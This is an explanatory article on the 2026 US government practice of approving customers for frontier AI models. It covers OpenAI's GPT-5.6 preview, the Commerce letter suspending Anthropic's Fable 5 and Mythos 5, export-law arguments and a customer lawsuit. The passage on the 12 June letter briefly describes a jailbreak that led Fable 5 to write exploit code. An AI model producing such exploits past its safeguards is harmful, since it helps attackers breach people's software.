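# Government approval of customers for frontier AI APIs: effects on competition and downstream supply

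## What does it mean for a government to approve an API customer?

Under government approval of API customers, a state decides which organisations may use a private company's frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The company sells access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends requests over the internet to a model running on computers that belong to its developer or a cloud company, and the customer never holds a copy of the model. The United States first tried this in June 2026, when officials began approving the early users of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US AI developers.

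### From the provider to the end user

Most businesses rent a frontier model because they cannot afford to make one. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) cites an estimate that training a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, costs more than $100 million. A large network of suppliers and customers has grown up around the few companies that can afford this. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces links among about 9,700 organisations in public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. In that paper, an organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and the recipient is downstream.

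Four positions in that network matter for customer approval. A provider, such as OpenAI, develops a model and sells access to it. A cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs models on its own computers and resells access. A downstream builder makes a product that depends on the model, and an end user uses that product.

Harvey and Thomson Reuters both sell AI assistants to lawyers, and according to Qian and colleagues, both adapted OpenAI's models with their own legal data. Suppose a smaller rival, a start-up, sells a product that drafts contracts. When a lawyer requests an indemnity clause, the start-up's software adds some of the law firm's earlier contracts, attaches a secret key that identifies the start-up's account, and sends everything to the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes two routes for such a request, either straight to the provider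 or through a hosting company. The draft comes back by the same route.

The start-up pays by the length of the text the model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which announced the company's flagship model at the time, lists a price of $5 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $30 per million written. If the model read 20,000 tokens of old contracts and wrote a 2,000-token draft, the request would cost 16 cents, with 10 cents for the contracts and 6 cents for the draft.

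Some builders also pay to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The team behind CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions for this purpose. Qian and colleagues explain that providers do not hand over the model, so the builder uploads its data to the provider. The adapted version stays on the provider's computers, and a builder that loses access can no longer use it.

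A business can ordinarily get API access quickly, without any government official taking part. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, a business with an AWS account, the right permissions and a valid payment method can call most models immediately. Anthropic generally also requires first-time customers on AWS to describe their intended use and give a web address, but they get access as soon as they submit the form.

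"Customer" could mean the start-up, which is the provider's direct customer, or the lawyer, who is the start-up's customer. If a state approves the start-up, someone must still decide whether its client law firms may use the model through it. OpenAI limited its June preview to "a select group of trusted partners and organizations" and did not say in the announcement whether a partner could build the model into products for its own clients.

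### Four kinds of control

Officials, companies and journalists have used "approval" loosely for several different acts. A government can rule on a model, a customer, or a service already running, and providers also run their own checks.

| | Who decides | When | What a customer can know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approval | The state | Before release | Little in the US case: the tests are classified |
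| Customer approval | The state, from names that the provider submits | Before the customer's first request | Whether the provider has put its name forward, but no published criteria |
| Know-your-customer check | The provider | At sign-up, or when a customer wants a more sensitive model | Which documents to supply |
| Cut-off order | The state, through an instruction to the provider | After customers have begun to use the model | Nothing, in the 2026 case |

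Model approval applies to a product, regardless of who buys it. In the United States, it rests on the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough in cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to trusted partners, which are organisations that can use it before everyone else. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that this window comes earlier than a review before public release would.

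President Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models in the same order, but critics doubt that the disclaimer has much practical effect. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies cannot treat a review as optional after watching the government force a competitor's models off the market. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, so a builder waiting for a new model has no timetable to plan around.

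Under customer approval, the government decides which customers can use a model, and the model itself is unchanged. A model good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and officials want to keep it from the second group. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, by OpenAI's account, the company shared names and the government gave feedback. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. In public, OpenAI used softer wording, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That could mean only that the government received a list, but Altman's memo and the company's remarks to reporters both suggest that each customer needed the government's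 consent.

A White House official denied that the White House approves AI releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial and OpenAI's account could both be true, because OpenAI describes approval of customers, not models. The denial is harder to reconcile with The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, which reports that the Commerce Department signed off on the wide release of the same model.

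Would-be customers could learn little in advance about the criteria for approval. When the order appeared, Latham & Watkins noted that the criteria for choosing trusted partners had yet to be developed. Critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan objected that there were no published criteria and no way to appeal. Companies still wanted the status, which The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

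Providers were choosing their API customers long before governments became involved. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply its registered name and address, official documents and a description of what it does, and an individual may have to show a government-issued identity card. Banks call this kind of procedure a know-your-customer check. Providers' decisions can also be opaque, and OpenAI gives no further details about a particular refusal. But a business that fails the check keeps its existing access and can try another provider, whereas a government refusal could apply at every provider under the same regime. Anthropic and OpenAI went further with their strongest cyber models and picked the early users themselves, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak respectively. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access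 to frontier AI models*, the administration took over the choice of early users.

A cut-off order differs from all of these because it reaches customers after they have built on the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that a government letter arrived on 12 June without specific details of the security concern. Anthropic then disabled its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. Nobody had assessed those customers individually. The directive concerned foreign nationals as a class, but customers with no foreign staff also lost service.

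### Why rented access can end at once

A model is, for practical purposes, its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer releases its weights publicly. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run it. When a model is offered through an API, the weights stay on the provider's or the cloud company's machines, and each request succeeds only if those machines accept it. To end a customer's access, the provider disables a key or switches off the model, and the customer has no copy to keep using.

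The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that once a model's weights are public, there is no way to withdraw all existing copies. A government could forbid their use, but it would have to find the users to enforce the ban. This permanence reassures people who build on the model, but it is a drawback for security. The host of a closed model can fix a fault for all users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install the fix.

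Customer approval therefore works only when a company can refuse access to a model, which requires that the model's weights stay on company servers. Many builders use open-weight models through a cloud company for convenience, and that company can stop serving them. They can then run the same weights on another host or on their own machines, which builders using a closed model cannot do.

### Export licences and a domestic customer's staff

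An export licence is a state's permission to send a controlled item to a foreign destination. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for many goods and technologies with both civil and military uses. Under its rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in an American office also counts as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". BIS justifies this in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* on the grounds that no way of passing on technical know-how is more effective than working side by side.

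Under the ordinary rule, an American company needs a licence to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States only if it would also need one to send that technology to the person's home country. The rule does not cover permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. At a Chicago law firm, for example, it could apply to an Indian lawyer on a work visa but not to an Indian colleague with a green card.

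The June directive, as Anthropic described it, was broader. It covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. It was also hard to apply to customers who reach the model through another company. When the Chicago lawyer asks for a clause, the provider sees the start-up's key but not the lawyer's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that companies may therefore have to control every internal tool, automated agent or other system that passes requests to the model, as well as direct log-ins. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it could not reliably comply with a limit on foreign nationals alone. As a result, Americans lost access too.

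It is less clear how well export law applies to a model that customers access through an API. Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, summarises a deemed export as the release of "technology" or "source code" to a foreign person. A lawyer who receives a draft indemnity clause from the model does not receive its weights or code.

### Competition at two levels

A barrier to entry is a cost or condition that newcomers must meet before they can compete, and that established firms have already met or never faced. The $100 million cost of training a model is a barrier for new providers. Barriers have been much lower for downstream builders. A start-up could rent the same model as Thomson Reuters by filling in a form, although it would still need data, customers and the trust of lawyers. Requiring state clearance would add a barrier for these builders. Model approval, by contrast, affects providers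 first, because it can delay one company's release while a competitor's model stays on sale.

The two levels need separate treatment because a measure that helps one can hurt the other. In Qian and colleagues' mathematical model of one provider and two competing builders, policies that sharpen competition over quality between the builders raise the provider's profits and lower the builders'. They did not study customer approval, and because their model has only one provider, it cannot be used to study rivalry among providers.

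Some firms sell both access to their models and products built on them. Cen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which develops models, sells access to them and runs a public chatbot. If such a company can use its newest model in its own products while outside builders wait for clearance, the delay holds back customers that also compete with it.

### Two meanings of "supply-chain risk"

Supply-chain risk is the danger that a business will lose access to something it depends on. Cen and colleagues use the term chokepoint for a place in the supply network where a few organisations control the flow of an input, and warn that a local shock there can spread through the system. The contract-drafting start-up faces this risk because its provider could withdraw the model, either by choice or under orders.

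American procurement law uses "supply chain risk" in a different sense. The *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), a standard clause for defence purchasing, defines it as the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system in order to spy on it or disrupt it. The statute behind the clause, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* in the U.S. Code, gives agency heads powers over what the government buys. The Pentagon has been trying to apply the label to Anthropic since a dispute that began in February 2026, which the Center for American Progress treats as separate from the export controls of June. The label concerns suppliers that the government distrusts, whereas a start-up can suddenly lose access to a model even if it trusts the supplier.

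## How did customer approval work in the United States in 2026?

The US government approved individual customers for two models in the summer of 2026. About 20 approved organisations had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for 13 days before it went on general sale. More than 100 got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after a government order had taken it offline. Officials settled both cases through letters, requests and private meetings, so most public information comes from the two companies and from anonymous sources in the press.

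### Anthropic draws up the first list

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model very good at finding flaws in software, and kept it off public sale because hackers might exploit it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared a version with firms it selected, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, so they could strengthen their systems.

The White House opposed Anthropic's proposal to expand Mythos access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report from late April.

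Anthropic's own warnings had helped to alarm officials. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Sacks complained that this had worried everyone but conceded that there was "some truth to it".

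### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It had been delayed for weeks by political infighting over how restrictive and mandatory its testing programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which was to give the government a preview of up to 30 days. It was also to let developers ask whether an unreleased model counted as a covered frontier model, and "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access.

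Only the provision on trusted partners concerns customers, and it covers early access, not ordinary sales. It describes the choice of partners as joint and doesn't give officials a veto. The White House said the provision was meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government therefore wanted to get these models to some customers as well as keep them from others.

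The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to its section on frontier models. It does not stop agencies from restricting a model under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

The framework was not due until 1 August, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order did not define "covered frontier model". Officials had no finished procedure when the first difficult cases came up in June.

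### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received the letter that ended both services. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The ban on foreign nationals took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. Its older models stayed online.

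Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on less capable models. Many of them found the same flaws, and all of them could write the same exploit.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also had outside support from Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. He reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters, including O'Brien, that he had found no risks beyond those other public models already posed. Anthropic said that day that officials had described their evidence only verbally, which makes the government's technical case harder to judge.

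### Two approvals on 26 June

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline. Two parts of the White House, its Office of Science and Technology Policy and the office of the national cyber director, asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Axios's source said that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

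Altman and Lutnick discussed the model on Wednesday 24 June. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The next day Altman sent staff the memo describing approval "customer by customer". The Information reports that he hoped for a more general release a "couple of weeks later".

The preview opened on Friday 26 June. O'Brien reports roughly 20 approved customers, none of whom OpenAI had named. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reports that 20 partners got the models through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. OpenAI expected the list to grow the following week. It accepted the limits as the best route to a wider release, but complained in its announcement that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and others who need them.

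Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had approved a limited return of Mythos 5. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports more than 100 recipient companies and institutions. Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The total is close to the 120 that the White House had resisted in April, although it is unclear how many organizations were on both lists.

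Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, probably because of the number of users. Officials could review a list of a hundred or so organisations for Mythos 5, but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic had offered Fable 5. Fable 5's return therefore depended on a decision about the model itself.

Anthropic's posts confirm that the 26 June approval covered only Mythos 5 and that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Other accounts conflict on whether Fable 5 had partly returned before then.

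### How officials cleared a name

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the model's wider release. Neither OpenAI nor the government said which office reviewed the customer names OpenAI submitted or what it looked for, such as foreign ownership, security practices or intended use.

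| | GPT-5.6 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations cleared | About 20 at the start | More than 100 |
| Type of organisation | "Trusted partners", unnamed | US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers |
| Who proposed them | OpenAI | Not public |
| How the government acted | A request from two White House offices | Export controls, then approval from the Commerce Department |
| Criteria for each customer | Not public | Not public |
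| What followed | General sale on 9 July | End of export controls on 30 June, with wider access still under discussion |

The public also does not know how long a check took or whether officials turned anyone down. An organisation missing from the GPT-5.6 list could ask OpenAI whether it had put the name forward, but could not tell whether officials had refused approval or only delayed it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and co-author of a bill to regulate AI, described the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight." Officials may have applied consistent standards in private, but outsiders could not verify this.

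### The controls end, with conditions

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in Lutnick's letter, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

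Anthropic also published commitments to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and a significant amount of computing capacity for testing and research. It asked for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

Anthropic argued that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same work. Such a standard would give officials and companies specific criteria to debate, which they lacked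 on 12 June.

Customers who used Fable 5 directly through Anthropic regained access on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic promised to restore service "as quickly as possible" for those who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic had also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When the filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 model answers instead. A builder whose product debugs software may therefore have found the restored service less useful than before.

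Mythos 5 did not return to all its intended users when the export controls ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to extend access to the other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was blocking allied countries from the most powerful models. Officials thus still had a say over who could use Mythos 5 after withdrawing the order that had first given them that power.

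GPT-5.6 followed a week later. On 7 July a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch after further tests and meetings. OpenAI announced that night that the model would go on sale on 9 July.

### The White House denies giving permission

A White House official disputed that account. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Any tests or meetings with government experts were voluntary.

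Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who now criticises its policy, told reporters that the country had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. His description fits the GPT-5.6 episode better than the official's does. OpenAI agreed to limits on the model two weeks after Lutnick had forced a competitor's models off the market, and it said publicly that the government had requested them. The official does have a case on the formal position, because OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and there is no public sign of an order compelling it to hold the model back.

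The administration seemed to go further in July. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration had taken over the choice of early users. That week it had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for officials and companies to find and fix software flaws together. According to one source in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, the clearinghouse would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. The government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future launches through programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak.

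That would go well beyond the June order, under which the clearinghouse coordinates finding flaws and distributing repairs. The White House again denied that it approves releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, repeats the claim about partner lists but relies on CNBC, so the evidence still comes from two anonymous sources. Their account is better evidence of what the administration planned in mid-July than of what it did later.

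### The unpublished August framework

On 3 August, a White House official announced that the voluntary framework had been ready by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August, officials went through the final version with companies. Fortune (2026) names Meta and Nvidia among the others present and reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement.

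The administration then did not publish the framework. The June order requires secrecy for the tests of cyber capability and for the threshold that makes a model "covered", but not for the framework. When asked about this, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. Axios reported that it covers frontier models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so developers cannot be sure in advance whether their next model will be covered. It excludes open models and expressly does not restrict those already released.

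Most of the leaked detail concerns security during the government's 30-day review. The models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to their finished form. This would make the tests more informative, but the review could then delay a product that is nearly ready to sell.

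The leaks contain almost nothing about customers. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear which trusted partners would get early access, or whether foreign governments could qualify. A business could not tell whether to apply to the government or wait for a provider to nominate it.

### Who chose the first users of GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the public evidence suggests that it picked the first users itself. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes them as a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, with API developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests, and Axios mentions no government request. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Ruberry's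 *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) also present the staged launch as OpenAI's decision.

Everyone else waited only a short time. On launch day, Sweetman and Moneypenny (2026) announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that Microsoft would offer the model through a limited access programme on Foundry, its cloud service for AI models. Microsoft seems to have made it generally available there by the following day. Some downstream builders were also ready immediately. In a testimonial that OpenAI published, an executive at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, described building Astra into the product on launch day and cited results from the company's own tests.

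Ordinary customers waited only days for Astra, which is surprising because they had waited almost two weeks in June for GPT-5.6, a model with less cyber capability. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below the level that OpenAI calls "critical", at which a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Roytburg and Nolan report that in tests on Firefox and Chrome, GPT-5.6 Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the critical level.

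One likely reason is that OpenAI kept Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, which made the version on general sale less of a concern. Another possibility is that officials had already reviewed the model, and perhaps even the list of Daybreak members, before the launch. The framework existed by September, and in July CNBC's sources had predicted this kind of approval. Nothing public confirms that it happened, but a private understanding would be hard to detect from outside.

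### The position in December 2026

Ordinary customers can buy GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra without government approval. Approval now applies only to early access to covered models and to models, such as Mythos 5, that Anthropic reserves for vetted partners.

Early access may also have shifted from approval for each model to standing membership. In June, OpenAI submitted names for one model. By September, The Information was describing a "trusted partner" programme, which it called a White House whitelist. With standing membership, a company would not need clearance for each new model, but a company left out could miss every early release.

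The rules for joining are still secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration had not released the framework, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to give out information about it. Anthropic's customers also don't know whether the controls will return, because Lutnick's letter of 30 June left the Commerce Department free to bring them back.

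## What law allows it, and what can a refused customer do?

No federal statute gives the US government a general power to approve an AI company's customers. The Commerce Department relied on export law for its June letter to Anthropic, but lawyers doubt that this law covers using a model over the internet. One customer asked a court to decide, but dropped its case once the controls ended.

### The two grounds in the letter of 12 June

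Commerce acted through an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export a named item. BIS can send such a letter privately, and it takes effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop semiconductor sales to particular buyers in China. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received some as recently as 2025. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

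In the text Bloomberg published on 16 June, Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the department had never before used this provision against a commercially sold AI model.

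The second ground is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules BIS administers under the Act. BIS can require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in countries such as China and Russia. The provision would clearly cover a Russian intelligence unit trying to buy controlled software through a front company.

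The military-intelligence justification fits a worldwide ban much less well. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the firm finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. A Canadian programmer at a legal software company poses no obvious risk of this kind. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

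The first ground has a different weakness: Lutnick did not identify any controlled item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The Act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, such as a blueprint that a manufacturer needs to make a missile part. Mayer Brown says that if Commerce meant to control the models themselves, and not only their weights or source code, it would be the first such control. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 that covered model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it and announced in May that it would rescind it.

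Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure. In an 18 June letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public-notice process that they read section 4817 as requiring before the department identifies an emerging technology.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said they do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter. When a congresswoman asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the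 model's risks, and that CAISI, not BIS, handles such assessments.

His answer explains how BIS normally issues these letters, but it does not resolve the members' objection that Congress attached a separate procedure to the power over emerging technologies. If the members are right, Commerce would have had to base the whole order on the military-intelligence rule.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

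Even if both grounds are sound, Commerce can require a licence only for an export or a similar transfer. Suppose a developer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to fix a bug. The model runs on a server in the United States, and she receives its answer in Toronto. The weights never leave the server, so it is unclear what Anthropic has exported.

BIS dealt with similar questions about cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which are the agency's written answers to companies that ask how its rules apply to them. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises them:

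- In 2009, BIS concluded that a cloud company is not the exporter when a customer uses its computers to create controlled data and then sends that data abroad.
- In 2011, BIS applied the same reasoning to a cloud company's foreign IT staff. The company does not need deemed-export licences for them, even if they can see customers' controlled data.
- In 2014, BIS considered programs that customers use online without downloading them. It concluded that the seller does not export the software.

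The 2014 opinion is the closest to the Anthropic case. The company that requested it described customers who use an application, "including all its features and functions", in the cloud (BIS, 2014). A customer who uses Fable 5 through an API does much the same. Latham & Watkins credits the opinion with letting the online software industry grow quickly, because sellers did not have to treat each customer's use as a possible export.

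Commerce could answer that the opinions were never a complete set of rules. Each one depends on its facts, and BIS was not considering software that can write a working cyberattack when it wrote them. But all three were still on the BIS website in June, and companies had relied on them for years. Mayer Brown describes them as the department's consistent approach to remote access, which Lutnick's letter departed from.

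For foreign nationals inside the United States, the deemed-export rule applies only if a company "releases" technology to them. BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. An Indian lawyer in Chicago who receives an indemnity clause from a model learns nothing about how the model works. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release.

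Anthropic's own engineers are in a different position because some of them work directly with the weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights the clearest fit for export law. He adds that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, also sets out the reading most helpful to the government, which concerns the model's answers rather than the model itself. If "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, working attack code could itself be controlled technology. The code leaves the server and reaches the user, so sending it to a hacker abroad could be an export, just as it could be if an engineer wrote and emailed it. The advisory opinions would not help Anthropic here, because they concern software that stays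 on the server.

This argument supports controlling dangerous answers, but most of what a model writes is as harmless as the indemnity clause. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review also objects that Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name and never mentioned their outputs.

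Commerce might also point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. If a rival can rebuild much of a model this way, giving it access begins to resemble giving it the model.

The essay in Harvard Law Review answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code for machines to run. A skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from object code with considerable effort, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not make every use of a model a release. The comparison is less convincing for an organised campaign of millions of questions, but that would be a reason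 to block the accounts behind it, not everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a green card holder.

Congress has been considering a bill that would give BIS much of the power it claimed. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would let BIS require licences when foreign persons use controlled items over a network, if the commerce secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its sponsors were mainly trying to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres outside China. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS currently has "no authority to require a license" in such cases.

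Critics of the June letter treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June. If it became law, BIS would still have to specify by regulation which items and users the law covers.

Other statutes would not obviously have served Commerce better. The Treasury already uses sanctions law to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but that law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Before any of these events, Mark and Scher (2025) concluded in *Governing AI R&D* that an approval system for AI models would need new legislation. They expected courts to require clear authority from Congress for a decision of such economic importance.

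### Why a request is harder to challenge than a letter

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a request from two White House offices, with no public sign of a licence requirement. Formally, OpenAI decided whom to serve. A business it left out would first have to prove that officials had made the decision, which the White House denies. It would then have to identify a government action that a judge could set aside. In Anthropic's case, there was at least a signed letter that cited specific legal provisions.

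The request put pressure on the provider because officials had just shown what could follow a refusal. An administration official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that officials had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause its release and sent the letter when that failed. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. A refused customer could cite that remark as evidence of pressure. The provider would have a simpler case than the customer, but OpenAI wanted permission for a wide release and had little reason to sue.

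The customer has no part in the process, even when the letter is binding. Under the June order, Anthropic had to apply for licences through BIS's online system. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "entities identified in Annex A" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce published no procedure for unlisted businesses to ask to be added to the annex.

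### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and its platform depends on Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

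Some of Legion's software developers are Canadians who work from Canada, which made Legion a better plaintiff than most of Anthropic's American customers. If a business with only American staff had sued, the government could have argued that the order did not apply to it and that its complaint was with Anthropic, which had shut everyone out. The government could not argue this against Legion, because the order plainly covered the Canadian developers.

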